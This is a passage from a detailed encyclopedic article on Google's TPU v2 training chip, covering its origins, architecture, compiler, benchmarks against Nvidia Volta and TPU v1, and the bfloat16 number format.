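# Google TPU v2: the first Tensor Processing Unit built for training

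## Why Google built a chip for training, and how it was released

TPU v2 is the second generation of Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a line of chips designed for neural networks. Google began using it in 2017 and announced it in May of that year. Its predecessor, TPU v1, could only run networks that had already been trained. TPU v2 could also train them, and Google designed it to be part of a larger machine. Each board holds four chips, and 64 boards, or 256 chips, connect to form a pod.

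A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of numbers, called weights, and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function. The weights start out random, so the network's output is useless at first. Training improves the weights using a large set of examples paired with correct answers, such as labeled pictures or recordings with transcripts. Inference means running the trained network on new input.

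### What training requires of a chip

Training repeats three steps. In the forward pass, the computer feeds an example through the layers. For a layer with weights $W$ and input $x$, it computes $z = Wx$ and then $f(z)$, which becomes the input of the next layer. At the end, a loss function measures how far the output is from the right answer.

In the backward pass, the computer goes through the layers in reverse and works out how much each one contributed to the error. If $\delta_{\text{next}}$ is the error at the following layer, the error at this layer is

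$$\delta = (W_{\text{next}}^{T}\,\delta_{\text{next}}) \odot f'(z)$$

Here $W_{\text{next}}^{T}$ is the next layer's weight table with its rows and columns swapped, $f'(z)$ is the slope of the nonlinear function, and $\odot$ means multiplying number by number. The weight update then combines the layer's error with its original input:

$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\,\delta\,x^{T}$$

The learning rate $\eta$ is a small number that keeps each change small. In practice the computer processes a batch of examples before each change to the weights, and goes through the whole collection tens or hundreds of times.

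Inference runs only the forward pass, which is less than a third of the work of training. *Google's Training Chips Revealed*, a 2020 Hot Chips conference talk by Norrie, Patil and colleagues, listed five ways training is harder on the hardware than inference. Most of them follow from the formulas above.

Training takes more computation than inference because the backward pass adds transposed matrices and derivatives for every layer. According to the speaker's figures, reported by Cutress (2020) in *Hot Chips 2020 Live Blog*, an inference takes about a billion operations, while training takes a billion billion or even a thousand times that.

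Training also takes more memory than inference. The weight update needs each layer's input $x$, and the backward pass needs $z$, so the machine has to hold both until the backward pass reaches that layer. This stored data can reach ten times the size of the weights. During inference, the chip can discard a layer's result as soon as the next layer has used it.

Training needs wider numbers than running a finished network, for which an 8-bit integer's 256 possible values are usually enough. In training, the learning rate makes each change to a weight tiny compared with the weight itself. With only 256 values available, a change much smaller than the gap between two values rounds to zero, and if every update does so, the network stops learning. Google's solution was bfloat16, a 16-bit format with a wide range.

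Training hardware also has to be more programmable, because researchers keep changing both their models and the rule for updating the weights. The TPU v2 team was still designing the chip when a technique called batch normalisation came out in early 2015. It improved training so much that the team had to change the design.

The remaining difficulty is that training is harder to parallelise than inference. Inference requests are independent, so a data centre can spread them over any number of chips. Chips that train one model together must maintain a single set of weights, so they have to exchange their changes after every batch. Norrie and colleagues described this as scaling up instead of scaling out. These exchanges make the network between the chips part of the design problem.

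### TPU v1 and the decision of 2014

TPU v1 had none of these problems to solve, because it was built for inference and Google bought GPUs (graphics processors) for training. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) traces the chip to a 2013 projection that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, Google would have to double its data centres to keep up. Google designed, built and deployed the chip in 15 months, and it was in use in the company's data centres in 2015. It had 65,536 multipliers for 8-bit integers and ran Google's networks about 15 to 30 times as fast as the CPU and GPU of its day. Its weak point was memory, which delivered 34 gigabytes a second, compared with 160 for the Nvidia K80 GPU it was tested against. Memory speed limited four of the six applications that the engineers tested, and they estimated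 that the K80's memory would have tripled the chip's actual throughput.

By late 2014, TPU v1 was in fabrication. Jouppi (2025) recalled in *Architectures for the AI Era* that the team realised training had become the limit on Google's production of new models. People thought a training chip would be too complicated to build, but the team decided to build one, together with a supercomputer to put it in.

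The training chip already looked too hard to build without adding a supercomputer, but a single chip would have been of little use. In a 2020 talk, Norrie and colleagues estimated that training one of Google's production models on a single TPU v2 would take 60 to 400 days. Spread perfectly over 256 chips, the same work would take between about six hours and a day and a half. Some of the production programs in the talk, such as the game-playing system AlphaZero, did not exist in 2014, so the estimate supports the team's decision in hindsight but is not the forecast that led to it.

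To keep the job manageable, the team invented as little as possible. According to Jouppi, the engineers started with a vector processor, a long-established design in which one instruction acts on a whole row of numbers, and added matrix operations to it. He compared this to the Cray-1 supercomputer of 1975, whose designers had added vector operations to an older kind of machine. The team chose this approach because compiler writers already knew how to program vector processors and the schedule left little time for research.

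The 2020 talk gave time and staffing as the two constraints, with the motto "A development day saved is a deployment day earned." It set out five goals:

- build it quickly;
- achieve high performance;
- achieve it at scale, across many chips;
- handle new workloads without special preparation;
- keep it cost-effective.

The Next Platform's *What Chip Startups Can Learn from Google's TPU Design Team* describes a retrospective that the team published through the IEEE, the engineering society. In it, the engineers divided their aims into those that had to be outstanding and those that only had to work. For example, they accepted an "unstylish" chip layout to protect the schedule. They also left out caches, the small, fast memories that automatically keep copies of recently used data, and had the compiler manage the on-chip memory instead. This made the hardware simpler to design and its timing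 easier to predict.

The designers wrote these accounts after the chip had succeeded, and the goals listed in 2020 may well be neater than the ones people worked from in 2014. The hardware is consistent with the accounts, though, because most of TPU v2 is conservative and the new ideas are mainly in the matrix unit, the number format and the links between chips.

### From announcement to published design

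Google disclosed TPU v2 in stages, leaving the engineering detail for last. At its I/O developer conference in May 2017, it announced a "Cloud TPU" with up to 180 teraflops (trillion floating-point operations per second) and a pod with up to 11.5 petaflops (11,500 teraflops). The one training result it gave was for a large translation model, which used to take a full day to train on 32 of the best commercial GPUs and now took an afternoon on an eighth of a pod. An eighth of a pod is 32 chips, so both systems used the same number of processors, but Google did not name the GPU or give exact training times.

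Google also withheld the chip's specifications. The Next Platform's *First In-Depth Look at Google's New Second-Generation TPU* had to rely partly on photographs, and guessed at the purpose of the ports on the board. Jeff Dean, who led the Google Brain research group, told the publication that the new TPU was "more of a design of an entire system" than the first. He also said that because the chip used floating-point numbers throughout, developers would no longer have to convert a trained model to integers before using it.

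Dean gave a keynote at the Hot Chips conference that August, mostly about deep learning in general, but a few slides covered TPU v2. McLellan (2017), who attended, reported in *Machine Learning for Higher Performance Machine Learning* that each chip had a speed of 45 teraflops and 16 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, which delivered 600 gigabytes a second. Slow memory had been the main weakness of TPU v1, and TPU v2's memory was more than 17 times as fast.

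Paying customers got access on 12 February 2018, when Google opened a beta at $6.50 per board per hour. Feldman (2018), in *TPUs Go Public on Google Cloud*, called this the first time a custom machine-learning chip would be available to a wide range of users. Supplies were limited. Early customers included the ride-hailing company Lyft and the investment firm Two Sigma.

The TPU board looked like good value against a GPU that Google also rented out, but not against the cheapest computing available anywhere. Feldman compared it with the Nvidia P100 GPU, which Google rented out at $1.46 an hour and which delivered about 20 teraflops at 16-bit precision. That is roughly 14 teraflops for each dollar of hourly rent, against 28 for the TPU board. In *2018 price of performance by Tensor Processing Units*, AI Impacts calculated that three years of continuous rental would cost $171,000, or about one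 gigaflop (a billion operations per second) per dollar. It concluded that the cheapest GPUs and even the cheapest cloud computing were better value. Both comparisons used peak performance figures, so neither shows what it cost to train an actual model.

Google made Cloud TPUs generally available on 27 June 2018 and cut the US price to $4.50 an hour on 24 July, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud TPU release notes*. It began an alpha release of whole pods in November 2018 and made them generally available in December 2019.

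Google Research's *Introducing the TensorFlow Research Cloud* offered researchers free use of a cluster of 1,000 Cloud TPUs (4,000 chips) for projects that needed a lot of computation. Google wanted participants to share their findings in return. The programme still exists in 2026, and Google Research's *TPU Research Cloud* now advertises more than 1,000 devices.

Google's full technical account came in 2020, in the Hot Chips talk and a journal article by its engineers. By then, customers had been renting the chip for two years, and Google had already put its successor, TPU v3, on the market. The IEEE retrospective followed in 2021. Cutress remarked that Google often discusses these chips well after it deploys them. Semiconductor Engineering's *Google Details Five Generations of TPU Training Supercomputers* (2026) describes a paper Google published that June, which starts its history of the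 training machines with TPU v2.

### 180 teraflops, and what "first" means

The 180 teraflops in Google's announcement is the performance of a board of four chips. This was easy to miss because Google used "TPU" for the whole board and described a pod as 64 TPUs. Tom's Hardware's *Google's 'Cloud TPU' Does Both Training And Inference* treated the board as a single chip and reported that it was 50% faster than Nvidia's new V100, known as Volta, which reaches 120 teraflops.

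| | Chips | Peak teraflops |
|---|---|---|
| TPU v2 chip | 1 | 45 |
| Volta V100 | 1 | 120 |
| Cloud TPU board | 4 | 180 |

Volta's peak speed per chip was about 2.7 times that of TPU v2, but the gap was smaller in practice. Google's engineers found Volta 1.9 times as fast on average on five programs from the 2019 round of the MLPerf benchmark, with both chips multiplying 16-bit numbers. Volta also has more than twice the area, after adjusting for the manufacturing process, so a buyer would care more about speed per dollar or per watt than about speed per chip.

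TPU v2 was the first TPU that could train neural networks, but GPUs had been training them for years, including Google's own networks. Google's engineers make the narrower claim that TPU v2 was the first production chip specialised for training. They limit the claim to production chips because academics had already proposed training chips, such as ScaleDeep, though as far as the engineers knew, nobody had manufactured them. Volta doesn't count as specialised because, although it had circuits for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks, it was still a general-purpose GPU that also served scientific computing.

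### Availability in 2026

Google still offered TPU v2 for rent in 2026, according to its documentation. In August, Google Cloud's *TPU v2* listed five configurations, from v2-8 to v2-512, each with the note "End date not yet set". The number in each name is the number of cores. Each chip has two cores, so v2-8 is a single board and v2-512 is a full pod of 256 chips. The same documentation describes a slice of "512 chips", apparently a mistake for 512 cores. The release notes, up to their entry of 1 June 2026, don't announce a retirement of TPU v2, although Google had by then made its seventh generation generally available. The listing shows that Google supports the hardware, but a customer may still find no free boards on a given day.

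## Inside the chip: cores, memory and compiler

TPU v2 has two identical processors, called cores. Each core has a matrix unit, a 128×128 grid of multipliers that does most of the arithmetic. The rest of the core supplies the grid with numbers and processes its output.

Norrie and colleagues presented this core as a series of changes to TPU v1, which had separate buffers between units that each did one fixed job. The engineers merged the buffers into a single memory, replaced the fixed circuits for nonlinear functions with a general-purpose vector processor, and attached the matrix unit to that processor. In TPU v1, main memory fed weights straight into the matrix unit, which works for inference because the weights never change. Training changes them after every batch, so the engineers connected main memory to the on-chip memory instead, with data moving in both directions.

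### One matrix multiplication, step by step

Suppose a core has to compute $z = Wx$ for one layer and a batch of examples. The weights and inputs are initially in the chip's high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The program starts a direct memory access (DMA) transfer, which copies them to the core's vector memory, 16 megabytes of fast on-chip storage, while the core does other work. When the copy finishes, the hardware sets a marker called a sync flag, which the program can wait for before using the data.

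Next, the vector unit loads the numbers into its registers and pushes them into a queue that leads to the matrix unit. The weights go in first and stay there, one in each of the 16,384 cells. Then the inputs stream through. On every tick of the clock, a cell multiplies the input passing through it by its own weight, adds the product to a running sum from the cell above, and passes the sum down and the input sideways. For the cell in row $i$ and column $j$,

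$$s_{i,j} = s_{i-1,j} + x_i\,w_{ij}, \qquad s_{0,j} = 0$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the weight that links input $i$ to output $j$. The sum that leaves the bottom of column $j$, after 128 additions, is one finished number of the result. For a matrix larger than 128×128, the software cuts it into blocks and adds up the partial results.

Engineers call this kind of grid a systolic array, an idea that dates from the 1970s. Its main advantage is that it saves energy. Jouppi pointed out that adding two 8-bit numbers takes only 0.03 picojoules in an older 45-nanometre process, and that a CPU multiplying matrices spends most of its energy on control logic and on fetching numbers from memory and registers. In the array, one fetch supplies an input to 128 multipliers, and the cells need almost no control logic. The drawback is that the array needs large batches, because the time spent loading a set of weights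 is wasted unless many examples then stream through.

The multipliers take 16-bit inputs in the bfloat16 format, but the sums are 32-bit numbers. The results go into a second queue. The vector unit takes them from there, applies the nonlinear function and stores the output in vector memory. Another DMA transfer can then copy the output back to HBM.

### The other units, and an instruction that starts eight operations

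The scalar unit runs the program. It fetches each instruction, does the simple arithmetic on single numbers, such as counting loops and working out addresses, and forwards the rest to the vector and matrix units. An instruction is 322 bits long and can start eight operations at once:

- two scalar operations;
- two vector arithmetic operations;
- one vector load and one vector store;
- one push into the queues for the matrix and transpose units, and one pop of their results.

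The remaining bits hold constants and one slot for miscellaneous tasks. Engineers call this design a very long instruction word, or VLIW. The compiler packs operations that can run at the same time into each instruction, so the hardware doesn't have to identify them.

The vector unit does everything that isn't a matrix multiplication, such as nonlinear functions and weight updates. It has 128 lanes, and each lane works on eight numbers at a time, so one vector operation covers 1,024 numbers. The original design handled only one number per lane, but the team had to change it for batch normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a batch from each value and divides by the standard deviation. The engineers broke this down into vector additions and multiplications plus one inverse square root. This took so many vector operations that they made the unit eight times as wide, and they also added a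 circuit for the inverse square root.

Each lane can access only its own slice of vector memory, so a separate unit moves data between lanes. It can transpose a 128×128 block, add up rows or rearrange columns. Training requires frequent transposes because the backward pass multiplies by $W^{T}$. The matrix unit can also transpose the weights as it loads them.

### Peak speed and the size of the grid

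The chip's peak speed follows from the number of multipliers. Each cell does two operations per tick, a multiplication and an addition, and the clock runs at 700 MHz:

$$2 \text{ cores} \times 16{,}384 \text{ multipliers} \times 2 \text{ operations} \times 700 \text{ million per second} \approx 46 \text{ teraflops}$$

Google rounded the chip's peak down to 45 teraflops when it advertised 180 teraflops for a four-chip board. The chip's vector units peak at less than 3 teraflops in total, so a program gets close to the chip's peak only if nearly all of its work is matrix multiplication.

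TPU v1 had one 256×256 grid, and a large grid has a real advantage. The data it needs grows with its perimeter, while the arithmetic it does grows with its area, so doubling the width doubles the work done on each number fetched. But many matrices are too small to fill it. A 128×128 matrix occupies only a quarter of a 256×256 grid, and the other cells do nothing useful. Google's engineers simulated image-recognition networks on three arrangements with the same total number of multipliers:

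| Arrangement | Share of multipliers in use |
|---|---|
| One 256×256 grid | 22–30% |
| Four 128×128 grids | 37–48% |
| Sixteen 64×64 grids | 38–52% |

In the simulation, going from one grid to four smaller ones multiplied utilisation by about 1.6 for about the same chip area. Going to sixteen added little and would have taken up more area, because the size of a small grid is set by the wires around its edges rather than by its multipliers. TPU v2 has only two grids, so the simulation supports the choice of 128×128 but doesn't show how many grids the chip should have had.

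Using two cores was also a compromise. As transistors shrink, signals take relatively longer to cross a chip, so the delays across a single core covering all of TPU v2 would have been too long. Many small cores would have avoided the long wires but made the chip harder to program. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) quotes the supercomputer designer Seymour Cray, who asked whether a farmer would rather plough with "two strong oxen or 1024 chickens", to illustrate the case for a few powerful cores.

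Google made the chip in a 16-nanometre process. Its engineers later gave the die size as under 625 square millimetres and the design power as 280 watts, up from 75 watts for TPU v1 but still low enough for air cooling.

### What the new memory changed

A chip's peak speed divided by its memory bandwidth is the number of operations it must do on each byte it fetches to stay fully busy. TPU v1 could do 92 trillion operations and fetch 34 billion bytes a second, so it needed about 2,700 operations per byte. TPU v2 can do 46 trillion operations and fetch 600 billion bytes a second, so it needs about 77. The halved peak speed accounts for a factor of two in this drop, and the new memory accounts for the rest.

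In HBM, the memory chips sit in stacks beside the processor on a shared base layer, which has room for far more wires than a circuit board. TPU v2 connects to four short stacks through thirty-two 128-bit buses, or 4,096 bits in total. A conventional server has at most eight 64-bit buses, or 512 bits.

Google's later bandwidth figures are higher than the 600 gigabytes a second it gave in 2017. Cutress noted 700 at the 2020 talk, and Jouppi and colleagues list the same number in their 2026 history. At 700, the ratio falls to about 66. Jouppi and colleagues also write that TPU v2 has 30 times the bandwidth of TPU v1, but 700 is only about 21 times TPU v1's 34 gigabytes a second.

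At a ratio of 77 operations per byte, a core would need to process about 77 examples at a time to stay busy if weights were the only memory traffic. Each 16-bit weight takes up two bytes and is used in $2B$ operations for a batch of $B$ examples, which gives $B$ operations per byte. Training needs larger batches because the chip also moves stored layer inputs, errors and weight updates. Wang, Wei and Brooks (2019), in *Benchmarking TPU, GPU, and CPU Platforms for Deep Learning*, tested networks in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer. With 2,000 or more units per layer, memory stopped being the limit only at batches of about 8,000, or 1,000 for each of the eight cores on a board.

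Memory also partly limited programs that suited the chip. Wang, Wei and Brooks, computer architects at Harvard, found that the translation model Transformer spent 19.9% of its time on operations limited by memory, and the image-recognition model ResNet-50 spent 13%. These operations were mostly simple steps between the matrix multiplications, and they did very little arithmetic on each byte.

### The compiler's work on a chip without caches

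Because TPU v2 has no caches, Google's compiler, XLA, must plan every transfer of data before the program runs. It can do this because a model in TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning framework, is a graph of operations on whole arrays. The graph specifies which data each operation uses, and variables have no hidden overlap in memory, so the compiler can work out what the chip will be storing at every point in the program.

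XLA first chooses a layout for each array. The registers hold 128×8 numbers, so an array 130 numbers wide needs two rows of 128 and leaves almost half the space empty. XLA must also start each DMA transfer early enough for the data to arrive on time, feed the matrix unit at exactly the right moments and fill the eight slots of each instruction. The chip has no instruction cache either, so XLA also schedules the loading of each new piece of code.

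The largest savings come from fusion, which means combining several operations into one. Without it, the chip would multiply a matrix, write the result to memory, read it back, apply the nonlinear function and write it out again. With fusion, the chip applies the nonlinear function to the result as it leaves the matrix unit. In tests by Google's engineers, fusion made programs on TPU v2 run 1.8 to 6.3 times as fast. In one image-recognition model, XLA fused 63 different operations with convolutions, the matrix-like step that is central to such models.

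The chip's speed therefore depended heavily on its compiler, which was new. On the MLPerf benchmark programs, six months of software work made TPUs 2.1 times as fast at the median and GPUs 1.3 times as fast. Wang and colleagues compared TensorFlow versions released between March and November 2018. For the models that gained most (the 90th percentile), the same TPU v2 board became 7 times as fast on fully connected networks and 9.7 times as fast on simple recurrent networks, which process sequences step by step. Their baseline used 32-bit numbers, and switching to bfloat16 made some models up to 1.8 times as fast, so the compiler may not account for all of the gain. Still, when customers first paid to use the chip in February 2018, its software left much of its speed unused.

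### SparseCore, disclosed six years later

TPU v2 also contains two smaller processors, called SparseCores, which handle embeddings. Google did not mention them at the time. *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) revealed that every training TPU since TPU v2 has had them.

An embedding is a lookup table that turns an item, such as a word or a video, into a row of numbers that a network can use. A table might have 80,000 rows, one per word, with 100 numbers in each. A training example uses only a few rows, so this step involves many small reads scattered across a huge table and hardly any arithmetic. The main cores are badly suited to this because they work on large, regular blocks. A SparseCore has 16 small units, each with its own channel to memory, that fetch rows, process them and write back the updates while the main cores do other work.

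Recommendation and ranking models, which rely on embeddings, gave Google a strong reason to include the SparseCores. In 2016, the class of networks that includes these models made up 61% of the work on TPU v1. The SparseCores use about 5% of the chip's area and power. Google has published measurements of their benefit for TPU v4 but not for TPU v2.

### TPU v2 against Volta and TPU v1

Volta's 1.9-fold lead on the five MLPerf programs came from versions that Google and Nvidia had each tuned and submitted. On Google's own production applications, however, Volta averaged only 0.4 times the speed of TPU v2.

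The difference arises mainly because the production programs used 32-bit arithmetic on the GPU, which is eight times slower there than 16-bit. Using 16-bit numbers on Volta requires an extra technique called loss scaling, and Google's developers, who worked on TPUs every day, had little reason to add it. Two of the six applications couldn't run on the GPU because nobody had written the embedding code, so the average covers four. The MLPerf result is the better guide to the chips themselves, since this result describes what Google would have got by moving its existing programs to Volta.

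The engineers also compared Volta's costs with those of TPU v2 and TPU v3. Volta had a larger die, used 1.3 to 1.6 times as much power in a 16-chip system, and cost 1.6 to 2.9 times as much per hour to rent from Google. The top of each range must be the comparison with TPU v2, which used less power and cost less to rent than TPU v3. The engineers concluded that the TPUs cost roughly half to three-quarters as much as Volta.

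That conclusion is about cost per chip, but buyers care about cost per unit of work. Volta did 1.9 times as much work as TPU v2 on the MLPerf programs. It used 1.6 times the power, so it did about 20% more work per watt. But it cost 2.9 times as much to rent, so TPU v2 did about 50% more work per dollar. The rental figure is weaker evidence about the hardware because Google set both prices.

The comparison with TPU v1 was much more one-sided. The engineers tested inference on LSTM0, a language model from the original TPU v1 benchmarks. At the same batch size, TPU v2 was 5.6 times as fast and cut the response time from 122 to 44 milliseconds. With larger batches, it reached 11 times TPU v1's throughput and still responded in 58 milliseconds. TPU v2 was faster despite having half the peak speed, because LSTM0 does so little arithmetic per byte of weights that memory had limited TPU v1 to about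 5% of its peak.

### The Harvard tests

Wang and colleagues provide an outside check on Google's figures, although Google's free research programme partly supported their work. They wrote ParaDnn, a tool that generates thousands of networks of different shapes and sizes, and also used six real models. They compared a full Cloud TPU board, which has four TPU v2 chips, with one Volta, and they call the whole board a "TPU".

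The board was faster than the GPU on every image-recognition network that ParaDnn generated and on 62% of the fully connected ones. On the real models, it was 3 to 6.8 times as fast. Divided among the board's four chips, that is 0.75 to 1.7 times the speed of Volta per chip, much higher than Google's own MLPerf result of about 0.53.

Software explains at least part of the gap. On ResNet-50, the board was 6.2 times as fast as the GPU running Google's code, but only 4.2 times as fast as the GPU in results Nvidia had published, which used unreleased libraries and which the researchers couldn't reproduce. With Nvidia's figure, one TPU v2 chip is about as fast as the GPU. The real models also ran with larger batches on the TPU, which favoured it. However, dividing the board's speed by four slightly understates the speed of one chip, since the eight cores lose time exchanging weight changes. The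 highest utilisation on image networks was 55% with one core and 40% with eight.

The study is more useful for showing which models suited the chip. The TPU board did better with large batches, while the GPU did better with small batches and very large fully connected networks. Each TPU core kept its own copy of the model in 8 gigabytes of memory, so the Volta GPU, with 16 gigabytes, could train larger models, and an ordinary CPU server with 120 gigabytes could train the largest. Sometimes the board was waiting for data. When ResNet-50 was trained with bfloat16, the CPU server that prepared the images couldn't keep up, and removing that bottleneck would have made training 34% faster. The study measured examples processed per second, not the time to reach a given accuracy.

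### Did TPU v2 have too few matrix units?

Comparing TPU v2 with TPU v3, which Google put into service in 2018, tests the balance between arithmetic and memory in TPU v2. TPU v3 has two matrix units per core instead of one and a 940 MHz clock, which together raised peak speed 2.7 times, to 123 teraflops. By the engineers' account, memory bandwidth rose only about 1.35 times. If memory had already been limiting TPU v2, the added matrix units would have sat idle and programs would have sped up by about 1.35 times.

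The MLPerf programs and Google's six applications both ran 1.8 times as fast on average. One application ran only 1.4 times as fast, close to the memory figure, and the others ran between 1.6 and 2.3 times as fast. So most programs could use more multipliers than TPU v2 had. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the multipliers, because TPU v3 also has twice the memory capacity, which allows larger batches and therefore more arithmetic on each byte. Wang and colleagues found that the larger batches made a big difference. Matrix multiplications that memory had limited on TPU v2 ran up to three times as fast on TPU v3 with doubled batches, while other memory-limited operations ran only 1.5 times as fast.

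TPU v3 has extra matrix units but is only 6% larger than TPU v2 in the same manufacturing process, because the engineers had learned from TPU v2 where the layout would be difficult and could pack the new chip more tightly. The hurried layout of TPU v2 saved time, but a tighter one could have held twice as many multipliers in almost the same area. According to Jouppi, most of the team was still busy getting TPU v2 running, so TPU v3 could change little in the logic besides the matrix units.

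## bfloat16: the number format made for training

bfloat16, the number format in TPU v2's multipliers, first appeared in DistBelief, the training system Google used before TensorFlow, where it reduced the amount of data that computers sent one another. This history comes from *A Study of BFLOAT16 for Deep Learning Training* (Kalamkar, Mudigere and colleagues, 2019), which credits Jeff Dean for it. Google's white paper *TensorFlow* (2016) describes the method. The software sent only the upper 16 bits of each 32-bit number (fp32) and filled the missing half with zeros on arrival. The engineers knew that a form of random rounding would have been mathematically correct, but filling in zeros took less computation.

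The TPU v2 team realised that this storage format would also work for arithmetic. Jouppi recalled that if the chip multiplied numbers in this format, kept every bit of the product and added up the products in fp32, it would get the same results as the existing software with much smaller multipliers. The team's one improvement was to make the chip round to the nearest value, where the software had cut off the lower bits.

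Before choosing the format, Google's engineers tested how much precision neural networks need. Cutting the inputs of matrix multiplications from 23 fraction bits to 7 did not reduce accuracy, but the sums had to stay in fp32. Some computations failed in fp16, the standard 16-bit format, because its range is too narrow.

The name bfloat16 was public before the chip was, but nobody outside Google had reason to connect them. The "b" stands for Google Brain, Dean's research group. TensorFlow's documentation listed the type by version 0.12, released in December 2016, and JMC, in *what is tf bfloat16 truncated 16 bit floating point*, asked other programmers how it differed from fp16. Dean's Hot Chips slides of August 2017 mentioned only "reduced precision for multipliers". The source code of TensorFlow 1.7, from spring 2018, still described the type as truncated fp32, for conversions only. When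 Google announced TPU v3 that May, TOP500's *google offers glimpse of third generation tpu processor* described "brain floating point" as the format TPUs use.

### Range and precision

A floating-point number works like scientific notation in binary. The exponent sets the scale and the fraction supplies the digits. A bfloat16 number with sign bit $s$, exponent bits $e$ and fraction bits $f$ has the value

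$$(-1)^s \times 2^{\,e-127} \times \left(1 + \frac{f}{128}\right)$$

The leading 1 takes up no storage, so the format has eight significant bits although it stores only seven. The three formats divide their bits as follows:

| | fp32 | fp16 | bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign, exponent and fraction bits | 1, 8, 23 | 1, 5, 10 | 1, 8, 7 |
| Smallest normal value | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ |
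| Largest value | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 65,504 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| Next value after 1 | 1.0000001 | 1.00098 | 1.0078 |

The extra exponent bits matter most for gradients, the numbers that tell the training program how to change each weight. Take a gradient of 0.00000001, or 10⁻⁸. Even with the special "subnormal" values that extend fp16 below its normal minimum, the smallest positive number it can hold is $2^{-24}$, about 6 × 10⁻⁸. The gradient is less than half of that, so it rounds to zero. In bfloat16 the nearest value is

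$$2^{-27} \times \left(1 + \frac{44}{128}\right) \approx 1.001 \times 10^{-8}$$

which is off by about 0.1%.

bfloat16 does badly when a program adds a small number to a large one. Suppose it adds 0.003 to 1. The two nearest bfloat16 values are 1 and 1.0078, and 1.003 is closer to 1, so the result is 1. Repeating the addition a thousand times still gives 1, when the right answer is 4. The matrix unit adds up 128 products in each column, and many of them are small compared with the running sum, so TPU v2 keeps its sums in fp32.

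Converting between bfloat16 and fp32 is easy because their exponents are identical. Google Cloud's *Improve your model's performance with bfloat16* explains that the compiler inserts the conversions automatically. When converting fp32 to bfloat16, the TPU rounds to the nearest value, breaks ties by choosing the value whose last bit is zero, and turns subnormal numbers into zero. Converting bfloat16 to fp32 adds 16 zeros to the end of the fraction and loses no information.

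### Exact products from a small multiplier

Multiplying two bfloat16 numbers adds no rounding error when the product is stored in fp32, unless the product is too large or too small for the exponent. Leaving aside the sign and the power of two, each bfloat16 number is a whole number between 128 and 255. The largest product is $255^2 = 65{,}025$, which fits in 16 bits, and fp32 can hold 24. Products of fp16 numbers need 22 bits and also fit, so the advantage of bfloat16 here is a smaller circuit.

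A multiplier combines every significant bit of one number with every significant bit of the other, so its area grows roughly with the square of the number of bits:

$$\frac{\text{bfloat16}}{\text{fp16}} \approx \frac{8^2}{11^2} = \frac{64}{121} \approx 0.53$$

The energy falls by about the same factor. Wang and Kanwar (2019), in the Google blog post *BFloat16*, put the saving over an fp32 multiplier at eight times, close to the nine that the same rule predicts. These ratios cover only the multipliers; the adders beside them still work in fp32 and get no smaller. The matrix unit can do fp32 multiplication in several passes when a program needs it.

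### Loss scaling, which fp16 needs

GPU users could work around fp16's narrow range by scaling the loss. *Mixed Precision Training* (Narang, Diamos and colleagues, 2017), a paper from Baidu and Nvidia, multiplied the loss by a constant $S$ before the backward pass, which multiplies every gradient by $S$ too. The program then divides the gradients by $S$ before it updates the weights. With $S = 1{,}024$, the gradient of 10⁻⁸ becomes about 10⁻⁵, which fp16 can hold.

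How much this matters depends on the network. The Baidu and Nvidia researchers trained six image classifiers, including ResNet-50, in fp16 with no scaling and matched fp32 on all of them. But the object detector Multibox SSD failed to train without scaling. It had been losing the gradients between $2^{-27}$ and $2^{-24}$, a range that includes the 10⁻⁸ in the example. Scaling by a factor of 8 brought it to 77.1% precision, against 76.9% in fp32. A large language model, bigLSTM, trained normally for 300,000 steps before it went wrong, and needed a factor of 128.

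$S$ is hard to choose. If it is too small, gradients still vanish. In an example from the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a factor of 65,536 still left 36% of the gradients at zero, and the last one became nonzero only at $2^{28}$. If $S$ is too large, gradients overflow to infinity and ruin the weights. Modern software adjusts the factor during training and skips any update that overflows, but when there are many chips, all of them must agree on whether an overflow has happened before any can continue. A format that needs no scaling avoids this step, which is convenient on a machine of 256 chips.

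Neither 16-bit format removes the need for a more precise copy of the weights. Narang and colleagues kept an fp32 copy and added the updates to it. When they updated fp16 weights directly, a Mandarin speech model lost 80% of its accuracy relative to fp32. The problem is worse in bfloat16, because rounding erases an update smaller than roughly 1/256 of the weight. *Revisiting BFloat16 Training* (2020) found that training entirely on 16-bit arithmetic units can match fp32, but only with techniques such as Kahan summation, which stores the part of each update lost to rounding and adds it back later.

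### Evidence that it matches fp32

Wang and Kanwar of Google reported that bfloat16 had worked as well as fp32 on a wide range of models, but they gave no accuracy figures for individual models. Storing more of a model's values in bfloat16 made Google's reference models 4% to 47% faster, or 13.9% on average, because each value takes up half the memory it would in fp32. They recommended keeping weights and gradients in fp32 and storing only the activations, the outputs of each layer, in bfloat16. They also advised running an occasional fp32 baseline as a check.

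Kalamkar and colleagues at Intel and Facebook supplied the accuracy figures. They had no bfloat16 hardware, so they ran the models on fp32 processors and rounded the inputs of each operation to bfloat16. They kept the training settings unchanged.

| Model and measure | fp32 | bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, images correctly classified | 57.4% | 57.2% |
| ResNet-50, images correctly classified | 75.7% | 75.7% |
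| GNMT, German to English (BLEU score) | 29.3 | 29.3 |
| GNMT, Vietnamese to English (BLEU score) | 17.1 | 18.3 |
| SR-GAN, image sharpening (PSNR, decibels) | 26.17 | 26.14 |
| Ad recommendation, large dataset (log loss, lower is better) | 0.12520 | 0.12520 |

The differences are small, except in the Vietnamese translation score, which was more than a point higher with the less precise format. This is probably chance variation between runs, which suggests that single runs can't rule out small losses either. Recommendation is the most demanding test because practitioners in that field consider a change of 0.001 unacceptable. Cutting off the lower bits instead of rounding raised the loss to 0.12537, which is well within that tolerance but supports the TPU team's decision to round.

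Intel was planning processors with bfloat16, so it had an interest in the study's outcome. But the study covers image, translation and recommendation tasks, and its results agree with Google's experience of using the format in production. Both tested bfloat16 inputs with fp32 sums and an fp32 copy of the weights, so they don't show that bfloat16 alone is enough.

### Where seven fraction bits are too few

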